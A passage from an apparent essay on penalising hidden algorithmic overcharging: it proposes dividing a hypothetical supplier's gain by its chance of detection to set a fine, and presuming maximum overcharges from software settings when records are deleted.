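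Both problems would shrink if courts calculated one fine for the whole scheme, by dividing the total gain by the chance of getting caught. Hillside's fine would be $959,000 / 0.15, or about $6.4 million. The court would only need to know how many baskets Hillside sold and the average markup, which an expert could estimate from a sample of records. Agreeing on the 15% would be difficult, since nobody counts the schemes that were never found, but even a rough figure would be better than ignoring those schemes.

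Companies fear bad publicity as well as fines. Instacart's share price fell on the news that the FTC was looking into its pricing tool, and the company soon ended its pricing tests. But a supplier that shoppers have never heard of has much less to lose from bad publicity.

If a company has deleted so many records that no fair sample remains, the court needs another way to estimate the overcharges, and it could use the software's settings. Hillside has no privacy reason to delete the 80-cent limit that its head of pricing set on the extra charge for eggs. A court could presume that everyone who bought eggs in the period paid the full 80 cents extra unless Hillside proves otherwise, which would make keeping the records cheaper than losing them.
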